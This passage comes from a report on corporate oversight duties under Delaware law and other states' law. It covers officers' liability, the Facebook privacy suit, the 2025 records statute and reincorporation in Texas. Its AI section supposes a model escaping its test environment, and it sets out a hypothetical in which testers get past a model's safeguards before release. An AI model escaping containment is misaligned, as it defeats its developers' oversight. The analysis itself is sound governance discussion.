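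Officers, like directors, are liable only if they acted in bad faith. Because Fairhurst had harassed employees himself, Laster thought it reasonable to infer that Fairhurst had consciously ignored signs of others doing the same. Few plaintiffs will have evidence like that, since an officer who neglects a warning has seldom committed the same misconduct personally. Laster found bad faith harder to infer for the period after November 2018, because Fairhurst had joined management's efforts to fix the problem. He also held that the harassment was itself a breach of loyalty, since Fairhurst had acted for selfish reasons and not for the company.

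### The board keeps control of the claim

About five weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. Sherry (2023) reports that he called harassment by the head of human resources "the most vibrant of red flags" but found no basis to infer that the directors had failed to respond. In 2019 a board committee had held a special meeting on harassment. Management had brought in outside experts and new training, set up a hotline for franchise workers, and ended compulsory arbitration of harassment claims. Leaving Fairhurst in charge of human resources after the party was a poor decision, but not a conscious failure to respond.

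Mayer Brown, a law firm, read the March ruling as extending oversight duties to all risks, including those not central to the business. That reading makes more sense for red-flag claims than for no-system claims. Directors who have seen evidence of serious wrongdoing can hardly ignore it just because it concerns a side business, but no board could set up reporting on every risk.

The claim against Fairhurst ended the same day. The shareholders had not asked the board to sue him, arguing that this would have been futile because nine directors faced liability on closely connected claims. Laster wrote in a two-page order that this argument failed once those claims had failed. The claims against Boeing's officers in the first suit had failed on the same ground.

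A claim against an officer belongs to the company, so directors who are not themselves compromised decide whether to bring it. They may prefer to dismiss the officer quietly, because a lawsuit is expensive and might uncover documents that embarrass them. Simpson Thacher (2023) observed that the final dismissal shows how hard it is for shareholders to sue over officers' misconduct, and raises questions about the January ruling's weight as precedent. *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera's article on AI and the oversight duty, describes the duty's extension to officers as still debated.

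Boards do sometimes sue officers. McDonald's sued Easterbrook and settled for $105 million, according to Goodwin (2023). A bankruptcy trustee, who takes over a failed company's claims, can also sue, and doesn't have to show that the board was compromised. Laster discussed a 2005 federal appeals ruling in a case that the trustee of Tower Air, an airline, brought against its former officers. The airline's safety director had allegedly told them about poor maintenance and missing repair records, and they had done nothing. The appeals court let the claim proceed, reasoning that lives were at stake and that only bad faith could explain their inaction.

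### Segway: everyday business problems are not enough

Segway, which makes personal transport devices, sued its former president, Judy Cai. Because the company was the plaintiff, nobody had to show that its board was compromised. Cai was president from December 2015, eight months after the Chinese company Ninebot bought Segway, until November 2020. The D&O Diary (2023) mentions declining sales in its account of the dispute.

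Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the suit in December 2023. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court of Chancery Emphasizes High Bar for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023) describes the decision as the first Delaware ruling since McDonald's to analyse an oversight claim against an officer. Will rejected the theory that neglecting "everyday business problems" could breach the duty, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. She also rejected the idea that officers are easier to sue than directors. She wrote that "bad faith remains a necessary predicate to any *Caremark* claim," as quoted in Sidley's *Bad Things Can Happen to Corporations*.

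Segway therefore ruled out reading McDonald's to mean that every problem an officer sees is a red flag. Officers see far more problems than directors do, so under that reading a company could bring an oversight claim against its former president after almost any bad year.

### What a charter can excuse

Since August 2022, Delaware has allowed a company's charter to free officers from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. The protection covers only claims that shareholders bring for themselves, such as a claim that officers carelessly misled them before a vote on a merger. It does not cover claims by the company or derivative suits, which shareholders bring in the company's name. The clause for directors is broader and also covers derivative suits.

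This difference matters little for oversight claims, because no charter can excuse bad faith, but it matters more if an officer was grossly negligent. Laster cited a 2010 ruling by Strine, then a Chancery judge, that an officer can be liable for failing, through "gross negligence or disloyalty", to share important information. An officer who recklessly failed to pass on a warning might therefore defeat an oversight claim and still owe the company damages for breaching the duty of care, whereas an equally reckless director would normally owe none.

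### Officers of an AI company

At a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the officers' areas might divide as follows:

- The chief executive is responsible for the whole company, and so for getting serious findings from every department to the board.
- The head of safety tests models for dangerous abilities and checks the safeguards against misuse. The testers need a reliable way of reaching her, and she must pass on a failed test that she cannot deal with herself.
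- The head of security protects the company's computers and the models' weights, the learned numbers that someone could copy to steal a model. An intrusion would fall in this area, and so might a model that broke out of its test environment.
- The chief scientist directs research and training. He would be the one to report an unexpected ability that appears during training, or evidence that the company's tests no longer measure what they should.

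Laster tied the duty to an officer's actual responsibilities rather than to a job title. A head of safety who ranks below the executives may not be an officer, but she would still be an agent of the company, with an agent's duty to report what she learns.

Laster did not prescribe a form for reporting upward. A memo describing the failed test and its possible consequences, sent to someone with the power to act, would clearly qualify, but a green box on a slide would not if the officer knew it was misleading. Matera argues that when a company uses AI for monitoring, warning signs can include alert rates that stay stable for no clear reason or results that conflict with whistleblowers' complaints. A safety head who sees such signs should report that the monitoring itself may have failed.

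Suppose an AI developer called Pellworth has a policy of holding back any model that could help a novice attack industrial machinery until its safeguards block requests for that help. Ten days before one such model is due for release, testers get past its safeguards in an afternoon. The head of safety describes the test in a memo to the chief executive and recommends a six-week delay. The chief executive replies that a competitor is about to launch and that Pellworth can improve the safeguards later. Pellworth releases the model on time. A month later, criminals use it to shut down a city's water pumps, and Pellworth pays $300 million to settle the resulting claims.

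The head of safety has probably done her duty. She had a system for finding the problem and reported it to the chief executive, who could act on it. She may also have had to tell the board, but that is less certain. Laster wrote that officers may report to "more senior officers or to the board", which suggests that telling the chief executive is normally enough. But he also discussed a 2009 ruling about the insurer AIG, in which Strine inferred that two senior executives had known of fraud and should have told the independent directors. Those executives were also directors, so the ruling does not settle whether officers who are not directors must do the same. The argument that she had to tell the board would be strongest if she knew that the chief executive was deceiving it. If the directors asked her about the safeguards and she hid the result to keep her job, she would be acting in bad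 faith.

The chief executive's position depends on what he told the board. If he gave the directors the memo and explained why he disagreed, and they let the release go ahead, he made an honest, if possibly terrible, business decision. If he told them that testing had gone well, he knowingly kept them from doing their job. The Tower Air ruling would help a plaintiff show that he ignored the danger in bad faith, although that court was "less sure" about the officers' failure to tell the directors.

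The chief scientist might have heard about the test and reasonably assumed that the head of safety was handling it. His silence would be harder to justify if he then read a board paper he knew to be false. The head of security would have something to report if her logs showed customers probing the city's network.

Pellworth's directors could sue the chief executive for deceiving them, and would not be liable themselves if they had relied on him in good faith. Shareholders would find it harder to sue him. The more thoroughly he hid the test from the directors, the less likely they are to face liability, and the more likely a court is to let them decide whether to sue. The chief executive would also argue, citing Segway, that the release was an ordinary business risk, since Pellworth's policy was not a law. Danger to a city's water supply is very different from the falling sales in Segway,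 but neither that case nor McDonald's settles whether it counts as an ordinary business risk.

### Responsibility without power

Critics can fairly object that the duty falls on people who have responsibility but little power. A head of safety does not set the release date or her own budget, and the chief executive can fire her. At Regions, the bank that charged illegal overdraft fees, a senior lawyer said he lost his job for objecting to them. Directors can rely in good faith on an officer's reports, so a court may clear the board and still find the officer liable. Careful people might refuse the job, or protect themselves by reporting so much that directors miss the important warnings.

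The reply is that the duty requires only what such an officer can do, which is to make an honest effort to find out what is happening in her area and to tell her superiors. She is not liable because they make the wrong decision. The duty may even strengthen her position, since she can tell a chief executive who wants a softer report that the law does not allow her to hide the danger. Under the sentencing guidelines that Laster quoted, whoever runs a compliance programme day to day should have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. Boeing gave its chief aerospace safety officer that kind of access when it settled the first suit.

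This reply is convincing about an officer's liability but less convincing about an officer's power. The guidelines affect a company's penalty after a crime, but they do not give a head of safety the right to a budget or a place on the board's agenda. An officer who reports a danger and loses the argument is probably safe from an oversight claim, but the company can still release the model.

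## Facebook: how an oversight suit gets to trial

Oversight suits almost always end in dismissal or settlement before any director testifies. The suit over Facebook's handling of its users' data was the first to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Reaching trial took more than seven years, and the parties settled after one day of testimony. Before trial, the shareholders had to obtain the company's records, show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, and allege bad faith in enough detail to avoid dismissal. A 2025 Delaware statute has since made such records harder to obtain.

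### The quiz and the consent order

In November 2011 Facebook, now called Meta, settled an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The consent order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme, have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years, and give every director a copy of the order.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook let such apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz collected data on some 87 million people. Kogan's company sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. After the *Guardian* reported the sale in December 2015, Facebook obtained written assurances that the buyers had destroyed the data. It did not audit the breach or tell the FTC. In March 2018 newspapers reported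 that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data and used it in the 2016 presidential campaign. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the FTC's order.

### Getting the company's records

In April 2018 a construction workers' union fund demanded to inspect Facebook's books and records. Facebook produced 1,694 pages, of which 1,612 were blank or showed little more than a title. The fund sued for more, and the case went to a one-day trial on documents alone.

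Slights (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation*, explained that a shareholder demanding company documents needs a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if the shareholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which requires only "some evidence", the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. Facebook objected that the fund had not shown that the directors lacked a reporting system or ignored red flags. Slights replied that this was a question for a later suit, because shareholders would need the documents to prove an oversight claim.

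He relied partly on a British parliamentary committee's conclusion that the scandal would not have happened if Facebook had complied with the consent order. He also accepted newspaper reports, because a court can consider hearsay in a records suit if it is reliable enough. The *New York Times* had reported that Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, raised his concerns with the board in September 2017. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer and a director, allegedly yelled at him, "You threw us under the bus!"

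The consent order was important evidence. Slights described it as "much like positive law", which distinguished the case from one about ordinary business risk. The order also required Facebook to give the directors a copy. SolarWinds' shareholders had no comparable order to cite.

Facebook had evidence too. The outside firm had found in three successive assessments that Facebook's privacy controls met or exceeded the order's requirements, and in 2017 Facebook's staff had acted against 370,000 apps that broke its rules. This might have helped at a trial over the directors' liability, but it could not show that the fund had no evidence. Shareholders can still fail the credible-basis test. *Judicial Deference on Executive Compensation Decisions and Section 220 Demands* (Berger, Will and Sorrels, 2019) describes how Slights refused two other demands by Facebook shareholders the same year because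 they had no credible basis for suspecting disloyalty over executives' pay.

A shareholder who passes this test may inspect only records that are "necessary and essential" to the purpose. Slights ordered Facebook to produce board papers about the government investigations, its privacy policies and audits, and the questionnaires directors had filled in about their independence. He also ordered it to produce emails to or from directors, because there was evidence that they had discussed the subject by email and the redacted minutes revealed almost nothing. He denied access to emails that only managers had seen and to most of Facebook's contracts with other companies.

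Gaps in the records also help shareholders survive a motion to dismiss, because a judge may presume that oversight didn't happen if the documents don't show it. Zurn did this in the first Boeing suit. At trial, directors can testify about discussions that nobody wrote down.

### Counting the directors who cannot decide fairly

The current test for demand futility comes from another Facebook case, *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had paid to defend and settle a suit over a plan to let Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, sell shares without losing voting control. A shareholder then tried to recover those costs from the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge should ask three questions about each director:

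- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

One "yes" rules a director out. Demand is futile if the judge rules out at least half the board, as Goodwin's *United Food's “New” Delaware Demand Futility Test* (2021) explains. The judge counts the directors in office when the shareholder files the suit, so some may have joined after the misconduct.

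Suppose Harwick, the hypothetical elevator company, has twelve directors. A shareholder sues because mechanics signed off on brake inspections that never took place. She must show that at least six of the directors could not impartially decide whether the company should bring the suit.

| Directors | What the shareholder can show | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and three members of the safety committee | They read reports of the false inspections and knowingly did nothing | 4 |
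| One director | She owns the firm that Harwick paid for the inspections | 1 |
| One director | His main job is running the chief executive's family investment company | 1 |
| Two directors | They play golf with the chief executive | 0 |
| Four directors | They joined after the accident and have no ties to the others | 0 |

She has exactly six, so she can sue without asking the board. If the director with the family job had left it and become financially independent before she filed, she might have only five. The judge would then dismiss the suit, even though four directors had probably acted in bad faith. She could ask the board to sue, but the business judgment rule would generally protect a refusal.

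The privacy suit passed this test in May 2023. Laster found reason to doubt that a majority of the board would confront Zuckerberg, because many directors had close personal and business ties to him, according to SecurityWeek. If a powerful founder is among the defendants, shareholders can therefore rule out directors with close ties to the founder, even if those directors did nothing wrong themselves.

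### What the charter clause leaves

A charter's exculpation clause, which rules out damages for carelessness, also affects the demand-futility count. A director accused only of gross negligence still counts as impartial, because the clause removes any substantial likelihood of liability (Worcester, 2021).

Shareholders bringing an oversight claim must therefore allege bad faith. Facebook's shareholders accused Zuckerberg, Sandberg and nine other directors of ignoring red flags that the company was violating the consent order. They also accused Zuckerberg, Sandberg and a vice president of breaching their duties of care and loyalty by permitting the violations. A charter clause that protects directors does not cover what they do as officers, so Zuckerberg and Sandberg had less protection than the other directors.

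Laster refused to dismiss either claim. The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports that he called the 412-page complaint a detailed story of "recidivist lawbreaking", in which directors who knew of violations "either went along with it or consciously disregarded it". He also let an insider-trading claim against Zuckerberg proceed but dismissed similar claims against seven other directors.

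### One day of trial

Shareholders can demand far more evidence once their suit survives a motion to dismiss. Facebook had produced 4,675 records in response to the books-and-records demands. After the motion failed, the shareholders obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. The court also partly granted their request to penalise Sandberg and another director for failing to preserve evidence.

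The shareholders needed this evidence because a judge does not assume at trial that the complaint is true. They would have had to prove it more likely than not that each defendant knew of the violations and consciously let them continue. The directors could have answered that they trusted the outside firm's favourable assessments. In 2013, however, the same firm had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked how two partners, Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, used its data. To show bad faith, the shareholders would have had to connect warnings like this to individual directors.

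The shareholders would also have had to prove what the breach cost the company. This was probably easier than at Boeing, since the FTC had charged Facebook with violating the consent order itself. The shareholders also alleged that the directors had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. That would have been disloyal even if the board had monitored privacy well.

The trial opened on 16 July 2025, after four mediation sessions had failed. The next morning, both sides accepted a mediator's proposal to settle. The amount stayed under seal until 20 November, when a court filing showed it was $190 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion, so they settled for less than 3% of their claim. The court approved the deal in April 2026. Zuckerberg never testified, and no judge decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

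### Who pays

Insurers are paying for the settlement, as they did at Boeing. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports that Meta must also change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. The $190 million goes to Meta, but the shareholders' lawyers planned to request up to 30% of it, or $57 million, which would leave the company at least $133 million.

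Meta could not have reimbursed its directors for a judgment or settlement, because it would have been paying itself. In a derivative suit, Delaware's corporation statute lets a company cover only directors' legal expenses, and only if they acted in good faith. The company may, however, buy insurance for losses it cannot reimburse.

Such insurance gives both sides a reason to settle. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has made a final finding of it, so a judgment of bad faith might leave the directors to pay damages themselves, and they might not have the money. Shareholders had less reason to worry about that here than at Boeing, since Zuckerberg is a billionaire. The difficulty of proving what each director knew may better explain why the shareholders accepted so little.

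### The 2025 statute

Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 25 March 2025. It limits most inspections to nine categories of records. These include the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors in connection with the board's actions, annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their "functional equivalent".

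To get anything else, including emails and text messages, a shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are necessary and essential. Under the old law, the shareholder only had to show that the need was more likely than not, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). Companies may now also black out anything not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025). They may also require any later complaint to incorporate everything they produced, so that a shareholder cannot quote only the damaging pages.

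Judges were already reluctant to order companies to hand over emails, so the change is smaller than it looks. In December 2025 the Court of Chancery considered a demand under the old law, which Morris James (2026) summarises as treating informal materials as "the exception and not the rule".

The first ruling to interpret the new law is a weak precedent because the company never properly appeared in court, so nobody argued for a stricter reading. In *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, Wright (2025), a magistrate, granted a former chief executive nearly all the records he wanted from the company, an events business. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* explains that Wright found a compelling need where records are pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and the nine categories cannot supply the information.

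*Hindsight Is 20/20?* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court held in March 2026, by three votes to two, that a judge may in exceptional circumstances consider evidence that emerged after the shareholder made the demand. This could have mattered at Facebook, because the fund made its demand in April 2018, before the newspaper report about Stamos appeared that November and the parliamentary report the following February.

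The court also upheld other parts of SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the case concerned protections for deals in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. The challengers did not contest the restrictions on records, so the court did not decide whether those are valid.

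Shareholders who cannot get emails through a records demand are unlikely to get them another way before the judge rules on dismissal. In the door-plug suit, the pension funds wanted documents Boeing had already handed over in a federal case, to help show demand futility. Zurn refused in 2025. According to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025), she reasoned that the funds already had records from their Section 220 demand, that the law presumes a board can manage the company's claims, and that no exception applied. Copying the files would have cost Boeing little, but the funds would have been using evidence from a lawsuit to establish their right to sue.

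### Blue Bell and the 737 MAX under the new rules

Marchand could still have pleaded most of his case against Blue Bell's directors, because board minutes would have shown most of the oversight gaps that Strine listed. Marchand would have had more trouble showing what managers knew and did not pass on, since reports that never reached the board fall outside the nine categories. He might have found some of the warnings in regulators' files. The claim would probably have survived, because Strine inferred bad faith mainly from the board's lack of any system.

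The first Boeing suit would have lost more evidence. Minutes and board papers would still have shown that no committee was responsible for safety and that the board did little after the first crash. But the shareholders would have needed to show a compelling need for Muilenburg's emails to the board and for Collins's email about Medtronic, which Zurn used as evidence that the directors knew what good oversight looked like. Without Collins's email, she would have had to rely more on Calhoun's newspaper interviews and on the kind of inference Strine had drawn. Muilenburg's monthly summaries are a borderline case, because a report that directors read only for information may not be connected with any board action.

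Nobody kept minutes of the board's call on 23 November 2018, which might have helped the shareholders. A judge could have ordered Boeing to produce an equivalent record, perhaps management's talking points, and the shareholders would have had a stronger case for requesting emails about the call. Both requests would have been harder to justify if Boeing had kept brief, uninformative minutes.

The narrower rules may also weaken the presumption that undocumented oversight did not happen. Zurn applied that presumption after Boeing had produced many documents, including directors' emails. If a company hands over only minutes and board papers, its directors can plausibly say that their emails would show them asking about safety. A judge could answer that the company was free to produce those emails. That answer is convincing when the minutes never mention the risk, but less so for a red-flag claim,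 which may depend on what directors did between meetings.

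## Tesla's move to Texas: directors' liability outside Delaware

Delaware's 2025 statute made oversight suits harder to prepare, but a company that wants still more protection for its directors can reincorporate in another state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the new state's law will then generally govern the directors' duties wherever a shareholder sues. The board proposes the move and the shareholders vote on it. The headquarters, staff and factories can stay where they are.

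### Tesla leaves Delaware

In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery rescinded a 2018 pay package for Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, worth up to $55.8 billion. Musk soon polled users of X, his social network, on whether Tesla should move to Texas. Tesla's board gave the question to a special committee of one director, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Tesla to call second vote on Musk's pay package* reports that she proposed holding two votes at the same meeting, one on the move and one on reapproving the pay package.

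In Tesla's *Schedule 14A*, which asked shareholders for their votes, board chair Robyn Denholm wrote that Texas was already the company's business home, where its executives and many of its engineers and factory staff worked. She complained separately that the judge in the pay ruling had second-guessed the shareholders. On 13 June 2024, shareholders approved the move with 84% of the votes cast, excluding the shares of Musk and his brother Kimbal, according to Sidley (2024), the committee's law firm. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025, after Tesla had left the state.

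The pay dispute had nothing to do with oversight, but the move to Texas also changed which state's law governs the oversight duties of Tesla's directors. Texas rewrote its rules on directors' liability eleven months after the vote, so Tesla's shareholders had approved a legal system without knowing some of its most important terms.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, also left Delaware for Texas. Meta was exploring a move to another state in early 2025, according to *Meta Said to Explore Incorporating in a Different State*. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* summarises the twelve items on Meta's May 2026 ballot, none of which proposed a move.

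### Nevada: intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law

Under section 78.138 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, courts presume that directors and officers make business decisions in good faith and on an informed basis. To recover damages, a plaintiff must rebut that presumption and also show that the director or officer breached a duty to the company through fraud, deliberate misconduct or a knowing violation of law.

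This protection is automatic unless a company's articles provide for greater liability. It also covers officers in derivative suits, where a Delaware charter cannot shield them from claims of gross negligence. Some Nevada trial courts relied on a 2006 ruling to let gross negligence claims proceed, until the Nevada Supreme Court ended the practice in *Chur* (2020), a suit by the state's insurance commissioner, as Attorney at Law Magazine's *Nevada Supreme Court Rules Claim of “Gross Negligence” Doesn’t Plead Breach* explains. Paul Hastings' *Nevada Supreme Court Finds Knowing Violation of Regulations May Constitute Breach* reports that the court later held that knowingly violating administrative regulations may count as a knowing violation of law. That matters for oversight because many safety rules are regulations rather than statutes.

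Nevada's test is similar to Delaware's. Delaware directors act in bad faith if they knowingly neglect their duty, which is probably also intentional misconduct under Nevada's test. The directors of Harwick, the hypothetical elevator company, could be liable in either state if they agreed to ignore their lawyer's written warning. The results could differ in cases like *Marchand*, where the plaintiff had no such document and Strine inferred the directors' knowledge from what the minutes left out. A Nevada judge could refuse to draw that inference.

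### Texas: presumptions, a share threshold and fewer records

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) applies a similar liability test to every Texas company with voting shares listed on a national exchange, and other companies can opt in. The plaintiff must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers ("ultra vires"), and the complaint must describe the circumstances in detail.

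The Texas law also presumes that directors act in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law. Delaware's business judgment rule protects only decisions, which is why Allen could build an oversight duty around inaction in *Caremark*. The Texas presumptions cover "taking or declining to take any action". Even if a court accepted that directors who never thought about a risk had not "declined" to act, the plaintiff would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or one of the other exceptions, because the limit on liability covers any "act or omission".

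S.B. 29 does not mention an oversight duty. Directors of a Texas company may consider other states' court decisions, but ignoring them does not by itself breach the directors' duties. A shareholder therefore cannot win merely by showing that a board did not do what *Marchand* requires.

Before suing, a shareholder in a Texas company must ask the company to act. The company can then ask a judge to decide whether the directors reviewing the request are independent, and a ruling that they are stands unless new facts emerge. Two other provisions could stop a suit much earlier.

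Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. In Delaware a single share is enough. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the Texas threshold, but in a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion, so it would take a hundred pension funds with $300 million of shares each. Meta was worth about $1.8 trillion in May 2026, and if it had moved to Texas and adopted the maximum, the threshold would have been $54 billion. The union fund that began the Facebook privacy case would have fallen far short of that. The largest index-fund managers own more than 3% of many big companies, but they seldom bring derivative suits.

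The other provision limits shareholders' access to company records. Shareholders who have held shares for six months, or who own 5% of the company, can inspect its minutes and accounts if they have a proper purpose. They can't inspect emails or text messages unless the message itself carried out a corporate action. A listed company can also refuse a request if it reasonably determines that the request is connected with a derivative suit the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring. Shareholders investigating a board's oversight usually have a suit in mind, so a company could use this to refuse most requests of the kind that exposed the gaps at Blue Bell and Boeing. The shareholder can still ask a court to order inspection, and can seek documents once a suit is under way.

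### Blue Bell under Nevada and Texas law

Blue Bell had its headquarters in Brenham, Texas, but it was a Delaware corporation. If Nevada law had applied, Marchand could hardly have accused the directors of fraud or of knowingly breaking food law, because he had no evidence that they knew about the listeria. He would have had to argue that failing to set up any reporting was intentional misconduct, and persuade a Nevada judge to accept Strine's inference. He would have had a better case against the managers if he could show that they knew they were selling contaminated ice cream, but Nevada law would have protected them if they had only been grossly careless.

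Marchand would have had a harder case under Texas law. Blue Bell was a private company, so the new presumptions and the share threshold would have applied only if it had opted in. If it had instead been listed and had set the threshold at 3%, Marchand would first have needed to hold that stake, alone or with other shareholders. Blue Bell could then have refused his request for the minutes because he was likely to sue. If a court had ordered the company to hand them over, he could have shown that the board never regularly discussed food safety, but he would still have had to describe intentional misconduct in detail. The minutes show what the board failed to do but contain little evidence of why. His claim against the directors would probably have failed at one of these stages.

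### Washington: an open question

Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts have not decided whether state law recognises oversight claims. They had a chance to decide in a suit over labour relations at Starbucks, another Washington corporation. The shareholders alleged that between 2019 and 2023 the board had "utterly" failed to oversee how the company treated its workers and their unions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and a former Starbucks director, was among the defendants.

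The trial judge let the suit proceed, but an appeals court reversed that decision in December 2025. In *Joe W. Trimm Et Ano, V. Starbucks Corporation* (also known as *Trimm v. Kelly*), Díaz (2025) wrote that the court would not decide whether Washington should recognise Caremark claims. The shareholders had not asked the board to sue and had failed to show that asking would have been futile.

The court combined Delaware's three-question test for demand futility with Washington's law on exculpation. A Washington charter can free directors from paying damages except in a few situations, including intentional misconduct and a knowing violation of law. Starbucks's charter had such a clause, so the shareholders had to allege one of the two against a majority of the board. Their complaint alleged neither, and their lawyer had told the trial judge that they were not accusing the directors of knowing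 about violations and sticking their heads in the sand.

The Starbucks suit was a poor test of the oversight duty because the complaint itself described three board committees with responsibility for labour matters, and meetings in 2022 at which directors discussed unions. A Delaware judge would probably have dismissed it too. But Díaz also rejected the shareholders' point that Starbucks had produced no documents showing real oversight, finding it too general because it did not show what any particular director had done. In the first Boeing suit, Zurn treated missing documents as evidence that the board was not monitoring safety. If Washington courts keep to the stricter approach, a no-system claim against Microsoft's directors would be difficult even if the courts recognised such claims. However, the opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent, and the shareholders can sue again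 after asking the board to act.

The question was still open in December 2026, when Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) suggested that it might be harder to hold directors liable in Washington than in Delaware. A Washington charter might excuse bad faith that falls short of intentional or knowing misconduct, while a Delaware charter cannot excuse any bad faith. Examples of such lesser bad faith are hard to think of, since conscious neglect of a known duty is normally intentional.

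### Where the main AI developers are incorporated

Most of the largest American AI developers remain in Delaware, so the cases from *Caremark* to the Boeing rulings apply directly to their boards.

| Developer | State | What this means for an oversight suit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | Caremark duty applies; public benefit corporation |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Caremark duty applies; public benefit corporation |
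| Alphabet | Delaware | Caremark duty applies |
| Meta | Delaware | Caremark duty applies |
| Microsoft | Washington | Courts have not decided whether oversight claims exist |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Texas | S.B. 29 presumptions apply; only holders of at least 3% can sue for the company |

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the sale, describes bylaws that send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a specialist court that began hearing cases in 2024. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration. The bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials.

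The arbitration clause matters mainly for federal claims that a company misled its investors. It does not bar derivative suits, as law professor Mohsen Manesh notes in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). A separate bylaw restricts those suits to holders of at least 3% of the shares. A 3% stake would be worth roughly $53 billion at the offering's valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Fortune (2026) and Manesh gave lower figures, $45 billion and $37 billion, because they used lower valuations.

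SpaceX offered about $75 billion of shares to the public, so investors holding roughly 70% of them would have had to combine their holdings to reach $53 billion. Pension officials quoted by Deminor thought probably only Musk could meet the requirement. An early investor that had kept a very large stake might also qualify. But Musk is chief executive and chairman, is expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, and would be an obvious defendant in a suit over xAI's safety. If xAI released a dangerous model after its safety staff had warned the board, the directors might have acted in bad faith by Delaware's standard, but there might be no outside shareholder able to sue them.

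### Is competition between states good for shareholders?

Supporters of the Texas law think Delaware has become too risky for directors. In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed recent changes in Delaware law for higher costs and said the new rules would protect directors from frivolous suits. This extends Allen's argument for a demanding test. Supporters can add that Tesla's shareholders chose Texas by a large majority, and that nobody had to buy SpaceX shares. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) accepts that shareholder protection is a fair concern about SpaceX but calls that view of the dispute incomplete.

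The sponsor's complaint is weaker for oversight suits than for other kinds, because Delaware judges already dismiss most oversight claims. Skadden, a law firm, presents the August 2026 Boeing ruling as an answer to states that call Delaware unfriendly to directors. Delaware's 2025 limits on shareholders' access to company records also give more protection to companies that stay.

Critics object most strongly to the ownership threshold, because it does not distinguish good claims from bad ones. A judge can dismiss a frivolous suit after reading the complaint, but a 3% threshold also blocks a smaller shareholder who has proof that the directors knowingly ignored a danger. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large investors such as pension funds, wrote to SpaceX about its move to Texas and the related bylaws (CII 2026). Shareholders' consent does not fully answer this objection,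 since an index fund has to buy the companies in its index whatever their bylaws contain. People whom a company's products might injure have no vote on where it is incorporated, although they can still sue it for their injuries and regulators can still investigate it.

Share prices do little to settle the argument. Tesla's shares had fallen 37% in 2024 by mid-April as deliveries dropped, and the effect of a change in directors' liability would be hard to detect among movements that large. SpaceX's shares rose 67% above the offering price within three trading days, then lost more than 20% of their peak value by 23 June. The National Law Review (2026) attributes the fall partly to a backlash over governance and partly to cautious analysts and financial pressure. Investors already knew about the Texas provisions when the shares were rising. A count of lawsuits would also be ambiguous, because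 a drop in suits against Texas boards could mean that the law was deterring frivolous claims or that shareholders with good claims could no longer bring them.

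## OpenAI and Anthropic: oversight in companies with a public mission

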